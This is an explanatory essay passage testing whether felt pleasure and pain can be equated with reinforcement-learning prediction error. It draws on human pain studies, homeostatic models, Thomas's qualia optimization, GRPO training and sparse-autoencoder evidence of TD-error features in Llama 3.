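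The second study raises a different problem. Every shock was now moderate, and some predictions gave a range, such as "No pain to moderate pain", instead of a single level, such as "Low pain". People expected similar amounts of pain after these two predictions, but were more disappointed after the precise one. The TD error depends only on the average forecast, so it should have been about the same after both. The definition of joy and distress by Jacobs and colleagues fits the result better because it gives more weight to improbable outcomes, and moderate pain is less probable after "Low pain" than after the range.

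The pain ratings moved towards the forecast about equally whether the forecast was precise or imprecise. That doesn't fit the simplest version of the inference theory, in which precise forecasts get more weight. But Camerone, Tosi and Romano (2025) found in *The role of pain expectancy and its confidence in placebo hypoalgesia* that people's confidence in their expectations helped predict their pain, so the role of precision remains unsettled.

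### Why are most people happier than neutral?

If people's forecasts catch up with their circumstances, the identity claim implies that their feelings average out to neutral over the years. Brickman and Campbell proposed something similar in 1971, in the chapter that introduced the hedonic treadmill. According to *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, they compared adapting to new circumstances with getting used to a smell. A nice perfume or an awful aftershave is striking at first but soon fades, and people similarly return to "hedonic neutrality" after their circumstances change.

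Diener, Lucas and Scollon revised this theory in 2006. They argued first that people's usual level of happiness, or *set point*, is not neutral, since most people are happy most of the time. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* reports that they also argued that set points differ between people and can change, and that researchers have found lasting changes in well-being after unemployment and marriage. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* quotes Lucas's conclusion that "adaptation is not inevitable". *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* summarises Cummins's view that the usual level is about 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the mind maintains it much as the body maintains its temperature.

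A positive average error is a problem for the identity claim even if people's forecasts are often wrong. A learner changes its estimate by α times the error δ on each visit to a situation. If α is 0.1 and the errors average +0.5, the estimate rises by an average of 0.05 per visit, or 50 after 1,000 visits. If felt valence were prediction error, someone who had been cheerful for forty years would need an estimate that had been rising for forty years. But if the estimate stays within bounds and the learner uses the same α for good and bad surprises, the errors must average zero in the long run.

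Lasting happiness is possible if people learn more from bad surprises than from good ones. Their prediction errors would then average +0.5, the reverse of the −0.5 average for the depressed learner described by Eldar and colleagues. But this works only for people who always expect too little, which doesn't sound like most cheerful people.

A better reply is that the surveys often ask people to judge their lives, not report how they feel at that moment, and someone who answers 7.5 may not mean that they usually feel 2.5 points better than neutral. People could call their ordinary state "happy" because it is better than most states they can imagine. This reply weakens the evidence against the identity claim, but it also weakens the treadmill evidence for the claim, because the studies of lottery winners and accident victims depend on similar questions. It also doesn't explain lasting changes.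 If a person is still less happy years after losing a job, either their forecast is adjusting extremely slowly or their happiness depends partly on how things are going.

### Liking something you expected

Berridge and Robinson distinguish *liking* something from *wanting* it, and both from *learning*, which is forming and revising predictions about it. Researchers study liking in animals mainly by watching their mouths and faces when they taste something. Opioids change these reactions, but dopamine hardly affects them. In addiction, people can desperately want a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

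This is awkward for anyone who identifies pleasure with prediction error because of the dopamine recordings. If dopamine carries the error and the error is pleasure, changing dopamine should change how good sugar tastes. A defender could say that another signal carries the errors we feel when we eat, but would need evidence for that signal.

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, explains why animals might have both systems. What matters for survival is the nutritional value of food, but digestion takes time, and an animal needs to know sooner whether it was right to eat something. Its sense of taste provides a quick guess. Dayan represents this guess as a potential, Φ, of the kind that designers use in reward shaping, so the error without discounting is

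δ = r + Φ(s') − Φ(s) + V(s') − V(s).

Liking corresponds to the change in potential, Φ(s') − Φ(s). Suppose a morsel with a nutritional value of 1 always comes at the same time. The learner's value for the state before the morsel has settled at 1, and the potential rises from 0 to 1 when it tastes the food. The prediction error is 0 + 1 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 0, but liking is still +1. When the nutritional reward of 1 arrives, the potential falls back to 0. The reward and the fall cancel, so the learner doesn't count the food twice.

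In this model, a fully expected taste can still be pleasant. Dayan also simulated a very sweet food with no nutritional value and a nutritious food with no sweetness. The sweet one became attractive quickly but ended with a total value of 0, while the nutritious one gained value slowly. Dayan knows of no experiment that has made exactly this comparison. The animal would still like the sweet food after learning that it was worthless, because the potential stays the same. Pairing the food with sickness can change the potential, but this is a separate kind of learning.

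This is incomplete as a theory of pleasure. The potential has to fall again, and its changes add up to zero over any cycle of states. If every change in potential were felt, each sweet taste would lead to an equal amount of displeasure later, when digestion replaces the guess. People don't feel this displeasure when food turns out to be nutritious. Dayan doesn't claim that they do, but anyone who uses the model to explain felt valence has to explain why the rise feels good and the fall doesn't feel bad.

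### Is pain reward and happiness error?

The simplest way to explain the toothache is to use two quantities. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike equate pleasure with reward and happiness with TD error, so the expected ache is painful without being a new source of unhappiness. They give the example of Alice, who joins a trial of a drug that causes intense pleasure but reduces quality of life in the long term. She doesn't know whether she is getting the drug or a placebo. When the injections make her feel wonderful, she learns that she is getting the drug, and this bad news makes her unhappy despite the pleasure.

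This fits the difference between a painful sensation and disappointment about it, and Leknes's two questions come close to measuring them separately. But if the sensation depended only on a reward fixed by the temperature, people should have rated it the same in both sessions. Its rating rose by 2.3 points, from −1.2 to +1.1, not much less than the 3.1-point change in how they felt about the outcome. Either the reward itself depends on context, or people can't separate the sensation from their feelings about the outcome when they answer.

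Accepting the reply also means giving up the identity claim for pain, one of the clearest examples of felt valence. It also brings back the zero-point problem for pleasure and pain, because the two orchard robots have the same TD errors but rewards of opposite sign when they walk.

### Comparing the outcome with a goal

Berg says that an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it has minimal prediction error but is still in a negative state, because the penalty thwarts one of its goals. In his view, valence depends on how the outcome compares with what the agent is trying to achieve.

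If the agent's goal is to avoid pain altogether, a shock of −10 falls 10 short of that goal, however well the agent predicted the shock. So this reply explains the toothache. But it doesn't fit the formula Berg gives for reinforcement learning, because δ compares the outcome with V(s), which is a forecast and not a goal, so δ is 0 for the expected shock.

The replacement formula would be r − g, where g is the reward that counts as reaching the goal. For the first orchard robot, a goal of 2 gives −1 for the walk and +1 for the apple, while a goal of 4 gives −3 and −1. Subtracting g from every reward is a reward shift with c = −g. We can't infer the right goal from the robot's behaviour, because it tries to collect as much reward as possible and has no level at which it is satisfied. If we set its goal at the most it could ever get, it can never feel better than neutral.

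People have goals that are more than a number in a formula. A woman with a toothache wants it to stop whether or not she expects it to, so her desire still provides a standard when her forecast becomes accurate. But she may also enjoy the smell of lilac on the way to the dentist without having had any goal that it serves. Berg could say that she had an unconscious goal, but this explains very little unless he can identify the goal without relying on the pleasure.

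Berg gives a better example, body temperature. Cool water feels pleasant to an overheated person and unpleasant to a chilled one. The relevant goal here is a physical state that we could find by studying the body.

### Set points that don't adapt

One could combine this idea with prediction error by supposing that some of the body's expectations never change. However long a toothache lasted, the body would still expect healthy teeth, so the error would never go away. In the shock example, the estimate for the pause would stay at 0, and every shock would have an error of −10.

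But the learner in that example would never react to the light, whereas real people and animals learn to dread a shock and prepare for it. To do this, they would need a second forecast that does adapt. The person in the chair is certain that the shock is coming, and her fixed "expectation" of no shock has no influence on this belief, so it is really a bodily standard. Such a standard also fits badly with Berg's theory, in which only evaluations that support learning are felt, unless it feeds into something else that learns.

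Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give such standards a precise role. They represent the body as a list of variables, h₁, h₂ and so on, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point, h*. An animal's *drive*, D, measures how far its body is from these set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h_i* − h_i|ⁿ)^(1/m),

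where H is the state of the whole body and n and m are constants that control how quickly drive increases with distance. Reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H before) − D(H after).

For a single variable with n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A mouthful that takes a hungry animal from 4 units below its set point to 3 units below has a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. The same mouthful has a reward of only 4 − 1 = 3 if the animal starts 2 units below, and a reward of 0 − 1 = −1, a punishment, if it takes the animal from its set point to 1 unit above.

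In this theory, a reward of zero means that drive has not changed, so the zero point is no longer a convention. Behaviour can also reveal an animal's set point. An animal with a set point of 38 degrees would warm itself at 37, while one with a set point of 37 would not. We could still add a constant to every reward without changing the animal's behaviour in a task that never ends, but each reward would no longer equal the reduction in drive.

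Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. This result depends on discounting. They compare drive to height on a walk between two fixed places on a hill, where going down is rewarding and going up is punishing. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the walk starts and ends, so the walker has no reason to spend longer at the bottom.

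The same cancellation is a problem in the toothache case. Suppose a light warns of an ache that lasts two steps and then stops. The table compares three accounts, again without discounting. The ache is 5 units from the set point while it lasts, and each step of it has a reward of −5 in the first two rows.

| What valence is | Light comes on | Ache begins | Ache continues | Ache stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
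| TD error | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward compared with a goal of no pain | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Movement towards the set point | 0 | −5 | 0 | +5 |

Defining valence as movement towards the set point explains why even an expected ache hurts when it begins, and why it is a relief when it stops. But the valence of an ache that continues unchanged is zero under this definition, because the body is getting no further from its set point. This version therefore doesn't answer the original objection that a toothache still hurts after a week.

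The theory also offers a way to see set points as expectations. Keramati and Gutkin note that drive can measure how improbable the organism's present state is. In this sense a week-old fever is a surprising state for a human body, even if the man who has it knew he would wake up with it. Dayan describes a related possibility, that evolution has given animals a function that estimates something like their expected lifetime from the state of their bodies. Changes in this estimate would replace reward. Pain would then reflect a fall in an inherited estimate, and learning to expect the pain wouldn't cancel that fall. A steady ache is still a problem for this account, though, because the estimate falls when the ache begins and then stays the same.

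A defender of set points could use distance itself instead of movement. That makes the steady ache unpleasant for as long as it lasts, but the best possible state is then a distance of zero, so nothing could ever feel better than neutral. To include both the ache and the pleasure of relief, the theory would have to combine them, for example as

valence = movement towards the set point − k × distance from it,

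where k is some positive number. A man whose temperature is 2 degrees too high and is falling by half a degree an hour would then have a valence of 0.5 − 2k. He would feel good if k were 0.1 and bad if it were 0.5, and neither his forecasts nor his body's set point would tell us which.

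## What would the account imply for artificial agents?

A few lines of code can compute a TD error, and it would be strange to conclude from those lines alone that the program feels anything. Any verdict on how an artificial agent feels therefore holds only if the agent is conscious, which its errors don't show. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* leaves consciousness aside, and Butlin lists it as a separate requirement for feeling good or bad. Berg, by contrast, holds that an error that drives learning is already felt.

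Some people think that things can be good or bad only for living things, because they have to maintain themselves. Butlin replies that animals also have good and bad experiences of events that don't help them survive, such as reproduction, and that a machine could copy the internal processes behind those experiences. This leaves open the possibility that a machine could have such experiences, but doesn't make it likely that any existing program does.

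### Is a SARSA agent happier than a Q-learning agent?

SARSA and Q-learning both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of what each action is worth in each state. SARSA, whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, corrects this estimate with the error

δ = r + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a),

where a' is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the best available action there, whatever the agent goes on to do:

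δ = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

The difference matters because learners usually take a random action now and then, in case they have missed something better. SARSA's estimates, unlike Q-learning's, account for these random actions.

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* concludes that SARSA is happier on average than Q-learning. The proof uses two quantities. V*(s) is the value of a state under the best possible behaviour, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and behaving perfectly afterwards. If an agent has learned V* and takes action a, its average error is Q*(s, a) − V*(s). No action is worth more than the best one, so this error is never positive, and it is negative whenever a is worse than the best action. This is why, of the two orchard robots that waited in the shed half the time, only the one using Q-learning had a negative average error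 there.

If this were a discovery about welfare, a developer could make a robot feel better by changing its learning rule without changing its behaviour. The idea has some appeal, since the Q-learning robot is a little like a person who compares every day with the best day they could have had. Broekens and Dai also use the subtraction V*(s) − Q*(s, a) to define regret.

But Q-learning doesn't learn from this error. Daswani and Leike compare the outcome with the value of the state, V*(s), whereas Q-learning compares it with the value of the action the robot took. The Q-learning robot's estimate for waiting in the shed is 18.53. When it waits, the error it learns from is 1 + 0.9 × 19.47 − 18.53 = 0, because that estimate already takes into account that waiting is the worse choice. Once the estimates have settled, both robots' learning errors average zero, and neither robot is happier than the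 other.

Before the estimates settle, Q-learning comes out ahead. A learner's errors add up to the total change in its estimates divided by α, and Q-learning's estimates end up higher. If both robots start with every estimate at 0 and α is 0.1, the errors add up to about 585 for Q-learning and 500 for SARSA. The gap of 85 is the same from any shared starting point. (These sums follow from the two learning rules and are not a published result.)

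The ranking therefore depends on which error the agent is supposed to feel, and it is better evidence of how much that definition matters than of how either robot feels. Berg and Broekens both connect feeling with learning, so their versions of the identity claim favour the learning error and do not support the view that SARSA is happier.

### Making an agent feel better without changing what it does

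In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) sets up a mathematical problem in which each agent has one score for performance and another for the quality of its experience, and the goal is to raise the second without lowering the first. (*Qualia* are individual conscious experiences, such as a pain or the taste of sugar.) His motivating example is a rat that has to cross a box when a light comes on. An experimenter could train it with shocks for staying or with food for crossing, and the rat might end up doing the same thing for very different reasons.

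To see what would follow, Thomas assumes, without arguing for it, that AI agents are conscious. He also assumes that processes that work like those behind human feelings produce similar feelings.

He first measures experience by cumulative reward. A designer can then add a bonus, c, to each reward on its way to the agent, and have the agent subtract c before using the reward. The two changes cancel, so the agent behaves exactly as before. Thomas proves that its experience score nevertheless rises by

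Nc/(1 − γ),

where N is the number of episodes and γ is the discount factor in the score. (The last step of each episode gets a larger bonus, to cover all the steps that would have followed if the episode had gone on forever.) With c = 1, γ = 0.9 and 500 episodes, the agent gains 5,000 points, and a larger c would give it as many more as the designer likes.

A computer stores a reward as a string of bits, so an observer can raise the reward without changing the machine, by reading the same bits as a larger number. In a later talk, also titled *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas gives an example in which one stored reward is 164, −36 or 37, depending on the convention. (The eight bits 10100100, for instance, give 164 if the first bit counts as 128, −36 if it counts as a minus sign, and 37 if the string is read backwards.) He calls a measure of experience *representation-exploitable* if changing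 the convention can alter it. If such a measure were right, an agent's pain would depend on how somebody outside the computer chose to read its memory.

Cumulative TD error can be exploited too. If the error is the number the program stores under that name, a programmer can add c when storing it and subtract c whenever the program uses it. If the error is instead the value of the formula r + γV(s') − V(s), the programmer can lower every value estimate by k and add k back before each use. This raises the error by (1 − γ)k. At γ = 0.9, for example, lowering every estimate by 10 raises every error by 1 without changing the agent's behavior.

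This is a good argument against identifying valence with a number in memory, but a defender of the identity claim can answer it by defining the error as whatever raises or lowers the learner's estimate. In both of Thomas's tricks, the program removes the extra amount before that amount affects anything, so the error so defined stays the same. The permanently pessimistic agent is a harder case, because it actually compares its rewards with low estimates.

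Thomas also suggests methods that would change the agent itself and not just its description. A designer could bias the agent's estimates downwards, or add a bonus to the error used to adjust its behaviour but not to the error used to adjust its estimates. Another method, *clipping*, replaces every negative error with zero.

Clipping negative prediction errors to zero could fail to spare an agent disappointment. Suppose an agent receives 1 or 3 with equal probability and learns only when a reward exceeds its estimate. Its estimate climbs towards 3 and never comes down, so the clipped errors shrink almost to zero while half of the rewards still fall about 2 short. If the agent feels the clipped error, it ends up feeling almost nothing, but if it feels the shortfall, it is disappointed half the time and hardly ever pleased.

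### Reinforcement instead of error

Thomas doesn't pursue these methods, partly because research on dopamine connects it more with wanting than with liking. He turns to what errors usually do to behaviour, and measures experience by the ratio

(probability of the action after learning) / (probability of the action before learning).

If an agent takes an action that had a probability of 0.5, and what happens next raises that probability to 0.6, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.2. The experience was good because the ratio is above 1, and would have been bad if it were below 1. Reinterpreting the computer's memory can't inflate this ratio, because doing so doesn't change how likely the agent is to act in a given way. Thomas proves this for agents whose states and adjustable numbers take discrete values, and conjectures that it holds more widely.

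Relabelling is no longer a problem, but the choice of baseline still is. The agent with two levers learned to prefer the better one whether its baseline was 0 or 4, but on Thomas's measure it would enjoy every pull with a baseline of 0 and none with a baseline of 4.

Thomas sees this as an opportunity. He took an agent that has to cross a grid of 25 squares and loses a point for nearly every move, and added 0, 1 or 5 to the error that adjusts its behaviour. He ran each version 100 million times, with 500 episodes per run. The average scores were −14.53, −14.48 and −14.19, so even a bonus several times the size of the usual reward did not lower the average score. He also built a task to show the danger, in which an agent can quit early for 1 point or continue to the end of a short chain for 10. An untrained agent, choosing at random, quits early three times out of four. A bonus reinforces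 quitting early before the agent has learned about the 10 points, and can badly damage its performance.

On this measure, a designer can make an agent's life pleasant by changing one setting. The change alters every update the agent makes, so it is more than a relabelling, even if it sounds too easy. The deeper problem is that reinforcement may not be what makes an experience good. Thomas offers it as a stand-in until he finds something better, and in his later talk he says he still has no satisfying formula or general definition of reinforcement.

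Other measures are also unchanged by relabelling. One is the mutual information between what an agent perceives and what it does, which is high if its perceptions predict its actions well. But an animal fleeing from fires could score as high as one running towards food, so a high score is no reason to call either experience good.

### Where is the error, and can the network register it?

Thomas's framework allows a trivial solution. The designer leaves the working agent unchanged, calls it part of the environment, and builds a second agent that lives in a world made for its pleasure. This solves the problem if only the second agent's experience counts. To rule this out, a theory has to specify which part of a machine has the feelings.

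This question arises for neural networks because the network that acts is separate from the program that trains it. A *feedforward* network produces an action by passing an input through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. The training program then obtains a reward and uses it to change the network's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. Butlin points out that the reward arrives too late to affect how the network processed that input. If a feeling about the input would have to arise during the forward pass, the reward can't have caused it. He credits a short version of the point to Andy Han, "Models don't see reward".

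A monkey that gets a drop of juice is still tasting it when its dopamine neurons fire, and their signal can affect what its brain does next. A feedforward network, by contrast, has already finished processing its input, so the error signal can't affect how it processes that input. Its weights will be slightly different when the next input arrives, but it has no record of what changed them.

Butlin states the assumption about the forward pass, and someone who accepts the identity claim may reject it. If the subject is the whole system, including the training program, the error does occur inside it. But this has odd results, because many training programs store the agent's past steps and train on them later, often more than once. If the orchard robot worked this way, its training program could compute the error for the bare tree several times, perhaps while the robot was picking apples. Either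 the robot would feel the same disappointment each time, or something other than computing the error must determine when it feels it.

Training also usually stops before people use a program. If valence is the error that changes the weights, a program whose weights are fixed at release could feel good or bad only during training, whatever users do to it afterward.

Butlin's argument doesn't rule out feelings in every network. For example, Laskin and colleagues use a method called *algorithm distillation* to train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on records of another agent's learning. The transformer receives rewards as part of its input, so it can connect a reward with the observations and actions that came before it and choose its later actions accordingly, without changing its weights. Because the reward affects later processing, it could in principle cause a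 feeling.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, needs no reward while it plays. One of its networks estimates how good a possible future position is, and this estimate affects which moves the program is likely to choose. This comes close to meeting Butlin's requirements for a valenced experience, which are that it should evaluate something present or imagined and influence behaviour by feeding into further thinking. But the estimate is a value, not a prediction error. If the estimate were felt, that would count against the claim that valence is TD error.

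Butlin is more doubtful about a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses Q-learning to train a neural network. The network estimates the value of each action, and the program normally takes the action with the highest estimate. He thinks these estimates resemble feelings of motivation more than feelings of pleasure, because they are not an input to any further evaluation. In his slides, he puts a question mark beside the condition that they must be such an input. Without that condition, the difference between AlphaGo and a DQN would be much smaller.

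### Marking answers against each other

Developers often train language models with a method called *group relative policy optimisation*, which doesn't use learned value estimates. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

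Suppose a model writes eight answers, and a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If six are correct, a correct answer gets only +0.25 and a wrong one −0.75. (The usual version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.)

Adding c to every reward also adds c to the group's average, so the shift cancels immediately. With TD error, the value estimates have to adjust first, so in this respect the method handles the arbitrary zero better. The group's average is also a reasonable estimate of how well the model should do on that question.

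But the model needn't have any such expectation. The training program calculates the average after the model has written all the answers, each without access to the others. An answer that earns half marks gets a positive number if the other seven earned nothing and a negative number if they all earned full marks, even though the model may have gone through the same steps to write it. If valence had to arise while the model was writing, it couldn't depend on this number.

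In the basic method, the number also doesn't vary from moment to moment within an answer. A brilliant first step counts as bad if the final line contains a mistake. And since the numbers in each group add up to zero, a model that gets every answer wrong has the same total as one that gets every answer right. It would therefore be a mistake to read these numbers as a record of how a model felt during training.

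### Error signals inside a language model

A language model might also compute prediction errors while it reads. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Llama 3 70B. They had it play a small game in which it chose left or right twice and then received a reward. The prompt recorded what had happened so far, so the model could improve without any change to its weights. It played 100 games of 30 rounds each, with random choices in the first seven rounds, and it often found the best route. A smaller version of Llama did no better than chance.

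A Q-learner fits the model's choices better than a learner that considers only the next reward does. The team trained *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break down the activity in each of the model's 80 layers into simpler components, called features. One feature in layer 34 correlated at 0.58 with the Q-learner's TD errors. Its activity jumped when the game's rules suddenly changed, much as the error did.

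When the researchers then switched this feature off, the model played worse and behaved less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature in the same layer with the weakest relation to TD error did not make the model less like a Q-learner. When they forced the original feature to a strongly negative value, later activity in the model also corresponded less closely to the Q-learner's values and errors. So the feature affects the model's decisions and doesn't just happen to correlate with TD error.

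This avoids Butlin's objection about timing, because the rewards are in the prompt and the model processes them before it makes its next choice. If TD errors are felt wherever they help a conscious system to learn, this is a better candidate for felt valence than anything in the training program.

This result is still far from evidence of feeling. A correlation of 0.58 means the feature accounts for about a third of the variation in the error. The results also don't identify the zero point, the level of activity that represents no surprise. The type of autoencoder that Demircan and colleagues used turns every negative feature value into 0, so in ordinary use a single feature can't be positive for good surprises and negative for bad ones. It could still represent both if a moderate level of activity stood for no surprise, as the resting rate of a dopamine neuron seems to. But the researchers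 put the feature and the error on a common scale before comparing them, and the correlation would be the same whichever level of activity was neutral.

In a second experiment, the errors belonged to other agents. Llama read the records of 50 Q-learning agents finding their way across a grid and had to predict their next moves. It predicted better when the records contained the true rewards than when the rewards were random. The team found features with correlations of at least 0.75 with the agents' TD errors, and switching off four of them made the predictions considerably worse. But Llama could track these errors without feeling anything about them, just as a sports commentator can follow a goalkeeper's disappointment without sharing it. Butlin raises a similar doubt about signals in language models that seem to represent things as good or bad. They influence which tasks a model chooses,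 but he thinks they come more from modelling a character than from reinforcement learning.

The third experiment had no rewards. Llama read a long sequence of names produced by a random walk around a network of 15 named points, and learned to predict which name could come next. The team again found features that resembled TD errors, but these were errors in predicting which points would come up and how soon. A positive error of this kind means only that a point came up sooner or more often than predicted. That would be good or bad only if the point had some value, and the points in this task had none.
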